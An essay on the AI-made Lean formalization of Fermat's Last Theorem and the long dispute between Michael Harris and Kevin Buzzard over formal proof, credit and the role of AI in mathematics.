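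False statements are the main danger in this way of working. If an agent relies on a false lemma, Lean will accept the step, and the agents may discover the mistake only when others fail to prove the lemma. The agents therefore usually used informal reasoning to check that a statement was true before any of them tried to prove it.

One such check, on a test case for Ribet's theorem, turned on whether a certain collection contains one object or two. If each object counts as 1 divided by the number of its symmetries, the total has to be 5/12. Claude first remembered the answer as one. But a single object would contribute 1 divided by a whole number, which can't equal 5/12. Two objects with 4 and 6 symmetries give the right total:

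1/4 + 1/6 = 5/12.

Claude noticed that 5/12 did not fit and corrected the answer to two. A number theorist would call this a sanity check, and it is close to what Harris means by a heuristic. The method could fail. On the last morning, an agent reported that it had approved a false lemma. Another agent had caught it by computing a case that the first had only argued about.

The proof follows a simplified version of Wiles's argument that Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Taylor wrote up in 1995. To rule out one possibility for the Frey curve, mathematicians usually cite a theorem that Barry Mazur published in 1978, but the agents used an argument from his 1977 paper instead. Claude discovered this when it reread the finished part after a remark by a human reviewer. The substitution amounts to an eleventh version of Wiles's proof, which supports Harris's claim that there are many.

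Buzzard explains that the argument works only for prime exponents from 17 upwards. An earlier Lean proof covers the regular primes, which include every odd prime below 37, and Fermat proved the case of exponent 4. Together these results cover every exponent greater than 2, because each is a multiple of 4 or of an odd prime. A solution for exponent 34, for instance, would give one for exponent 17, since x³⁴ = (x²)¹⁷.

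Prove2Me had checked the theorems one at a time, so Anthropic rebuilt the whole proof as a single project. The build fails if the proof relies on anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out the trick used in the bogus short proof that Trail of Bits published. The independent checker nanoda also accepted every part.

Buzzard first saw the news in an email that he thought was from a crank. He later compiled the proof himself, which takes nearly twenty times as long as compiling Mathlib, even on a 96-core machine. The proof also passed when he ran comparator, a tool that checks that the theorem proved is the intended one and runs the proof through Lean's kernel again.

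A set theorist might ask whether Wiles's proof needs more than ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Harris mentions in his article that many steps in the proof appear to disregard these axioms. A proof in Lean doesn't by itself show that they are enough, because Lean's logic is somewhat stronger than ZFC.

### Buzzard's verdict and Harris's argument

Buzzard wrote on Xena that Anthropic's work "tells us essentially nothing" mathematically. He repeated that he was 99.9% sure of the proof, and added that most number theorists were 100% sure. As far as he could tell, the formalization follows the early literature faithfully and adds nothing to it.

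Harris said nearly the same thing in 2019. Both men think number theorists already had what they needed from Wiles's proof, and the muted response to Anthropic's announcement fits that view. Five days after the announcement, Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science, remarked that the formalization had "hardly caused a stir", though there was plenty of other news about AI and mathematics that week.

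Buzzard was excited for another reason, the run's success at autoformalization (formalization by an AI system instead of by hand). If AI can formalize thousands of pages in eleven days, he expects people will soon be able to formalize new research "on the fly". Machines would then check the Langlands programme and flag its incomplete arguments, and he would learn whether his "paranoia" about it was justified.

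Part of this forecast is already coming true, since Anthropic reports that Claude has formalized many of its own recent results while proving them. New papers by human authors may be harder to formalize. The agents that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem had a careful exposition to follow and thirty years of further writing about the proof, neither of which comes with a new preprint.

So far nothing has turned up to justify the paranoia. Asher used pairs of AI agents to compare parts of the Lean proof with the papers behind it. Many of the intermediate results differ from the published ones, and some cover only the Frey curve, but none of the differences he investigated established an error in the literature or in Lean. This mildly supports Harris's trust in experts to get such things right. It is weak evidence about the rest of the literature, because these are some of the most closely studied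 papers in number theory, and the Lean proof includes only as much of each theorem as it needs.

Harris's argument is also strongest for this proof. Conversation among experts can keep a proof sound if enough of them take part, and few proofs have attracted as many experts as Wiles's. When only a handful of people have read a paper, there may be little conversation to rely on, so a formal check would add more. Buzzard has always worried mainly about such papers.

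They also disagree about whether a formal proof can be built on. Buzzard told Anthropic that such AI-made proofs are "now robust enough to be built upon", since the later layers of this one rest on the earlier ones. Claude's own assessment, written about two weeks after the run, is less favorable. About two in five of the theorem statements inside the proof files repeat a statement in another file word for word. Moving the proof from Lean 4.30 to 4.33 meant changing 26% of the files, and 19% needed individual repair.

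Those repairs partly support Harris's remark about the videocassette, although anyone who keeps the old version of Lean can still run the old files. The layers work together within one fixed version of the proof, but mathematicians can't yet use the proof as they use Mathlib.

The proof is also hard to read. Anthropic removed the agents' notes before publishing the files because the notes mixed mathematics with bookkeeping. It published a written guide to the proof and some excerpts from Claude's reasoning, so a reader has a certified text and some explanation, which is part of what Commelin asked for. Harris would probably not count either as a dialogue among mathematicians, but he has made no known comment on the proof.

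Buzzard says he still has work to do. He is adding definitions to Mathlib, and he owes EPSRC the document that would let people explore the modern proof. He doubts Anthropic will write one, since the company formalized the older proof and will probably consider its job done.

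## Will formal proof become the norm, and who should decide?

In his Microsoft talk of September 2019, Buzzard called software such as Lean "part of the inevitable future of mathematics" and said it was only a matter of time before mathematicians started waking up. He thought that because computers couldn't read mathematics as people publish it, someone would have to teach mathematicians to write it in Lean, and that this would take a new culture. Harris collected these forecasts in his talk of January 2021, along with Buzzard's remark in *Quanta* in 2020 that digitizing mathematics was going to make it better.

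Buzzard spoke at the 2022 International Congress of Mathematicians, the subject's main gathering, held every four years. In his paper for it, he argued that computers might soon help prove theorems in areas where they had been no use before. In his slides for the talk, *The rise of formalism in mathematics*, he said he did not think this put researchers' jobs at risk.

Buzzard was still wary of AI in September 2025. In his slides for the Simons Foundation, he called hallucinations, the false statements that language models make with confidence, a major weakness because a single one can destroy a whole argument. Afterwards, Buzzard (2025) described the talk on social media as about a big decision that mathematicians would have to back or not. This is a softer claim than the one he made in 2019, because it leaves mathematicians a choice instead of treating the outcome as inevitable. He remained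 confident about Lean's reach, though. When Huschenbeth (2026), in *Searching a Kevin Buzzard Talk*, asked the Lean chat in February 2026 whether Lean could take in all of mathematics, Buzzard saw no reason why it couldn't formalize most of it.

By the autumn of 2026, Buzzard's colleagues were worried about their careers. In Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026), he mentions a postdoctoral researcher thinking of leaving research because of what it was about to become. A doctoral student stuck on a lemma saw ChatGPT prove it at the first attempt, and wondered what the point of it all was. Buzzard writes that he has been trying to listen to such people, and that he still wakes up every morning excited about the future of his field. Their stories don't show that universities are cutting posts, but they make the reassurance of 2022 look too simple, because people can leave research even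 when their jobs aren't being cut.

His 2019 forecast about writing formal proofs was wrong. AI systems can now read published mathematics and put it into Lean, as Anthropic's did with Fermat's Last Theorem, so formal proof can spread without mathematicians learning to write it. That would weaken Buzzard's case for Lean. He had said of his students, "First they understand it, then they formalize it, and then they really understand it." A student who leaves the formalizing to an AI system misses that deeper understanding.

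### What would it mean to beat mathematicians?

Harris gave his fullest reply to the forecasts in a January 2021 talk, "Should human beings be permitted to practice mathematics unaccompanied?" By "unaccompanied" he meant without a mechanical seal of approval. He said he would try not to answer the question and would instead look at what people must believe to ask it.

One such belief is that machines could "beat humans" at mathematics, a phrase Harris took from Buzzard's Microsoft talk. He accepted that it makes sense for chess and go, but asked what it would mean to beat people at convincing, explaining or philosophy. He showed the audience the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes's summary of the purposes that scholars give for proofs. A proof can verify a theorem, explain why it is true, introduce new techniques or organize results into a theory. A proof assistant clearly does the verifying.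 Harris thinks talk of beating people makes sense only to someone who sees proof as the main purpose of mathematics and a mathematician's proof as an approximation to a formal one.

For Harris, mathematics is "a way of being human". He quoted John Ruskin, the Victorian critic, who judged carved ornament by whether the carver had enjoyed making it. Someone who valued ornament for that reason would not care that a machine could carve the same piece.

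Mathematicians haven't always rewarded each other on that basis. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis complains that the profession gives its best jobs to whoever proved the hardest theorems and gives no credit for definitions. If he is right, a machine that proves harder theorems than people can is better at the work their employers pay for, even if mathematics has other value.

Buzzard takes a position between them. On Xena he admits that a few years ago many mathematicians would have said that the biggest prizes go to the people who prove the hardest theorems. But he rejects the charge that they are now changing the standard by talking about understanding, because experts have long known that prize-winning work brings understanding as well as hard theorems. To show what recent AI results can lack, he borrows an example from Scholze that Harris could also have used. It concerns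 the rank of an elliptic curve, which measures how plentiful its solutions in fractions are. Noam Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun gave a geometric explanation with their curve of rank 29. The newer curves of rank 30 and 31 came with only equations, and Scholze said that people hadn't really learned anything from them.

### Typists, referees and telephones

The word "permitted" in Harris's title raises the question of who would give permission. His precedent is LaTeX, the typesetting system in which mathematicians now write their papers. Before word processors, professional technical typists prepared manuscripts, but that trade has disappeared and mathematicians do the work themselves. As far as Harris could tell, publishers made the decision, and the leaders of the mathematical community went along with it.

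Harris expected formal proof to follow the same course. Enthusiasts predict that preparing a paper for machine checking will become as easy as typing LaTeX. Once it is easy, someone can make it compulsory, and the machine will take over the painstaking part of refereeing. He described this in terms from labour history, as a speed-up for authors and a loss of skill for referees.

Some mathematicians want referees to stop checking whether proofs are correct. In the thread begun by Massot (2021), in *Why formalize mathematics*, Adam Topaz said that a big part of the dream was for referees to think only about how interesting the mathematics is. But a referee often learns what is interesting in a proof by checking it. Harris warned that if nobody has to follow the argument, perhaps no one except the author and the machine will need to understand it.

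Harris reported that Buzzard answered this worry by saying that most of us don't know how our telephone works, and he asked whether the analogy was adequate. It describes quite well how mathematicians use each other's theorems, since Wiles relied on the Langlands–Tunnell theorem without checking its proof. But some engineer knows how each part of a telephone works, and Harris was asking about a proof that no one understands. By October 2026 Buzzard was describing something close to that when he wrote that the deepest AI-made proofs usually came with a poorly written document or none, and perhaps a Lean file that gave "super-human confidence" in the result but little clue to where the new ideas were.

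Harris also worried about lock-in, where an early technical choice becomes too hard to undo, because Buzzard had said that what students formalize "stays forever". Buzzard defined a complex number in Lean as a pair of real numbers, and Harris imagined a rival system from Google, called Spleen, with a conflicting definition. Programs can translate between systems, as Mario Carneiro's did for the prime number theorem, so a conflict need not lock anyone into one system, but it would still matter whose definitions people found convenient to build on.

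### A value or a point of view

Harris objects to claims that formalism is universally valid, not to people formalizing mathematics. In his essay on the Central Dogma of Mathematical Formalism, he distinguishes a value, which one person cares about and others may ignore, from what he calls a point of view, which is supposed to hold for everybody. On Silicon Reckoner, he calls formalism a legitimate value and compares it to an ethics based on religion.

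Harris applied the distinction to Lean on Silicon Reckoner in early 2022. He wrote that formalizing, as a value, may be interesting, enlightening or fun, and "your pleasures are none of my business". As a point of view, he argued, it implies that mathematicians are wrong to stay away and that someone will eventually compel them to join in. Harris admitted that nobody in the Lean chat was calling for compulsion, although one user, Filippo Nuccio, had found the idea of an authority enforcing formalization "very nice".

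Buzzard can predict that universal use of Lean is "inevitable" without thinking that mathematicians should use it or wanting anyone to force them. But a young mathematician who believes his forecast has a reason to learn Lean whether or not it appeals to them. Harris thinks money can add to this sort of pressure.

His main example is the Hoskinson Center for Formal Mathematics at Carnegie Mellon University, which the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson endowed with $20 million. At the opening, Hoskinson predicted that more and more journals would follow the new "paradigm" and that it would transform even peer review. He also hoped to create "a marketplace for deduction", because checking that software is correct is much the same problem as checking a proof. Hoskinson mentioned Buzzard and Scholze when explaining why he chose to support Lean.

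Harris borrows a distinction from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre to explain the danger. A practice such as mathematics has internal goods, which only people who take part in it can recognize, and it needs external goods such as salaries and buildings. A sudden supply of external goods can push the practice towards ends its members did not choose. Harris contrasts this with how the Fields medallist Vladimir Voevodsky tried to win mathematicians over to formal proof. In 2011 Harris heard him predict that within five years no serious journal would accept an article without a formal verification. That didn't happen, and Harris concluded that asserting a dogma isn't enough to impose it.

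Hoskinson's twenty million dollars can pay for researchers and better tools, but it doesn't give him a vote on any journal's editorial board. The people at the centre had more modest aims than he did. In Massot's thread, Jeremy Avigad, who had a say in the centre's name, called the technology "just a tool to help us do mathematics better" and compared formalization to typesetting. Harris had made the same comparison eleven months earlier, when he was thinking about the typists.

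Harris has more direct evidence that money can restrict what mathematicians say. He heard of a colleague who shared his reservations about a collaboration between mathematicians and the AI company DeepMind but couldn't say so in public because of a non-disclosure agreement with a prominent Silicon Valley company. This is a single second-hand case, but the agreement kept the colleague from joining the kind of open argument that Harris and Buzzard have been having.

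### The quarrel in the Lean chat

Lean users began discussing Silicon Reckoner in their public chat in August 2021, soon after it started, but Harris did not find out until early the next year. Massot, his opponent in Paris, was among the harshest. In December 2021 he shared an essay on the reasons for formalizing mathematics, and another user warned him that people don't like being told they are frightened. Massot replied that his target was Harris, whose "non-sense ramblings" he did not want to advertise. Others were ruder, and someone suggested that Harris had dementia. Harris thanked Buzzard and Scholze for defending him "especially from the diagnosis of dementia", and said he hoped they were right.

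Harris's "Replies to my fan mail" combined jokes and insults with some real concessions. Nuccio had objected to Harris's sentence saying that pure mathematicians value a kind of understanding whose worth the market does not determine. Harris agreed that he had no right to speak for all of them, and pointed out that he had called the sentence "abusive and rather underhanded" on his older blog eleven months before Nuccio complained. He apologized to Avigad for any offence in calling one of Avigad's passages "militant" and "unsubstantiated", and in a later note he withdrew "militant".

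Harris denied being frightened or upset and wrote that his reaction to formalization was "boredom". He hadn't programmed since before he left Brandeis in 1994, and he expected finishing a program to please him about as much as weeding his garden, without the fresh air.

He also told Lean users that formalization was a marginal concern for mathematicians, and guessed that some of the anger in the chat came from frustration about this. Even if journals made it compulsory, he wrote, it would be as irrelevant to the content of mathematics as LaTeX, and more disruptive to the train of thought. This is hard to reconcile with his talk a year earlier, in which he feared that compulsory checking threatened referees' skill and perhaps the need for anyone to understand a proof. If those fears were justified, the content of mathematics would probably change too, because people find new theorems by understanding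 old ones. But he qualified this prediction, writing that enormous resources from the technology industry might alter the mathematical population, "and then all bets are off".

### Common but not compulsory

The technology industry did supply the resources, and by late 2026 formalization was no longer marginal. Xena notes that Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem completed a twenty-year-old list of one hundred theorems to formalize. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers, which he had found with Claude. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) reports that the proof appeared as four pages on his personal website and, the same day, as 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later, after several independent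 checks.

A mathematician with a new proof used to wait months for referees, and a rival could doubt the claim until they reported. With Lean, Alpöge could establish within a day that he had a proof, before anyone had time to read it. This use of Lean has changed the most since 2019. Buzzard's early examples were old theorems or papers already in print, so nobody's priority depended on the check.

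Lean has also brought disputes over credit. Volunteers had spent years formalizing Maryna Viazovska's work on sphere packing when the company Math Inc finished it with AI. In May, Baez (2026) warned in *AI and formalization* that AI companies could formalize famous results in ways people can't easily understand or use, while denying mathematicians the credit for doing it first. Massot blamed the companies. At a meeting of DARPA, the American military's research agency, Avigad told Math Inc's Jesse Han that what the company had done wasn't good for anybody. Han said the reaction had made him more determined to "formalize all of mathematics".

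Harris wrote about the affair that July on Silicon Reckoner (2026). He still disagreed strongly with Massot, including about Harris's own mental health, but he was glad to see Massot defend the core values of mathematics. He also praised Avigad's efforts to explain the moral challenges of mechanization. Four years after the quarrel in the chat, the three were on the same side, because the volunteers had wanted to build something together and learn from it.

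Math Inc's proof ran to about 200,000 lines. Lean can easily check that much code, but Mathlib's volunteers also want definitions and theorems that other people can find and reuse. Mathlib doesn't accept reviews written by AI, and it has a backlog of contributions waiting for human reviewers. So the community that relies most on machine checking still needs people, whose time is scarce, to decide what is worth keeping. This gives Harris more support than he might have expected in 2022.

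Formal proof is not compulsory for mathematicians in general, and ten years after Voevodsky's deadline, no leading journal appears to demand a Lean file with every paper. Individual readers can still set their own conditions, as Buzzard did when he refused to read the AI-written answer to Grothendieck's question until he had a Lean version. If enough experts do the same, anyone who wants an AI-made result taken seriously will need a Lean proof, even if no committee adopts a rule. This seems reasonable where a system can produce a plausible argument in an hour and an expert might need weeks to check it. The same requirement would be much harder on a human author without access to the best AI models. A general rule would make such authors depend on the companies that sell those models, and Harris already complains that the industry is pushing academics into subscriptions.

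### The Leiden Declaration

In 2026 mathematicians also began to make collective decisions about AI. The Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics appeared about two months before the International Congress in Philadelphia that July. By the time Harris wrote about it in August, more than 3,300 people had signed it, and the International Mathematical Union, which runs the Congress, had endorsed it. It recommends, among other things, that credit and responsibility for mathematics should belong to people, not automated systems.

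Harris, who spoke on a panel about the declaration at the Congress, supports that recommendation. In *Mathematics is not rational, really!*, on Silicon Reckoner, he discusses two well-known mathematicians who don't support it. Timothy Gowers argues that if an AI system chose its own problems, solved them and formalized the solutions, leaving no serious doubt that they were correct, a person would have nothing to take credit or responsibility for. Thomas Hales gave the same reason, among others, for not signing.

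Harris answers that authorship is a social convention and that deduction cannot settle who should have it. He would give it only to something that intends to be an author. If falling blocks happened to spell out a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, he writes, they would not be its author. On responsibility, he points to the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, after which nobody suggested blaming the tank and the courts spent decades considering who was at fault.

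He is right that a Lean file can certify a theorem without settling who should get the credit. But calling the decision political doesn't make the arguments for it equally good. Gowers describes a case where putting a person's name on a proof would mislead readers about who found it. Harris's comparison with blocks doesn't answer that objection, because an AI system that searches for a proof does more than falling blocks do. His Bhopal comparison works better, because someone still has to answer for publishing a result, even if one machine found it and another checked it.

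Harris was frustrated to hear speakers at the Congress treat AI as a natural phenomenon, because he regards it as the product of decisions by a few very rich and powerful people. He wondered whether he could assert his own right to decide by forbidding anyone to formalize his future articles. Hales called this irresponsible and warned of collapsing bridges and crashing planes, later explaining that he had been thinking of catastrophic software bugs. Harris accepts that formal methods matter for software, but he expects formalized mathematics to develop alongside autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

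Harris knows he couldn't enforce the stipulation. It also conflicts with his own principle that other people's pleasures are none of his business, since somebody might enjoy formalizing one of his theorems. But it works well enough as a protest, because it treats formalization as something a person may refuse.

Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, want mathematicians to use AI to repair and formalize the existing literature, which Buzzard would welcome, but they also ask the profession to respect people who choose not to use it. Scholze, a member of the new Association for Human Mathematics, has said that he will not use AI and is ready to "die on that hill". In September, an advisory group of senior mathematicians, including three Fields medallists, asked the AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on their private models and to help pay for people to understand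 the results.

Harris titled a 2025 talk "Mechanization of mathematics: who decides?", and others have since taken up the question well beyond his newsletter. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) similarly complains that asking what will happen to mathematics treats mathematicians as spectators. He thinks they should ask what they want to happen. Scott Aaronson published the essay on his blog and introduced it with a request from three colleagues, who were surveying theoretical computer scientists about how FOCS, one of the field's two main conferences, should change now that machines prove theorems better than people do.
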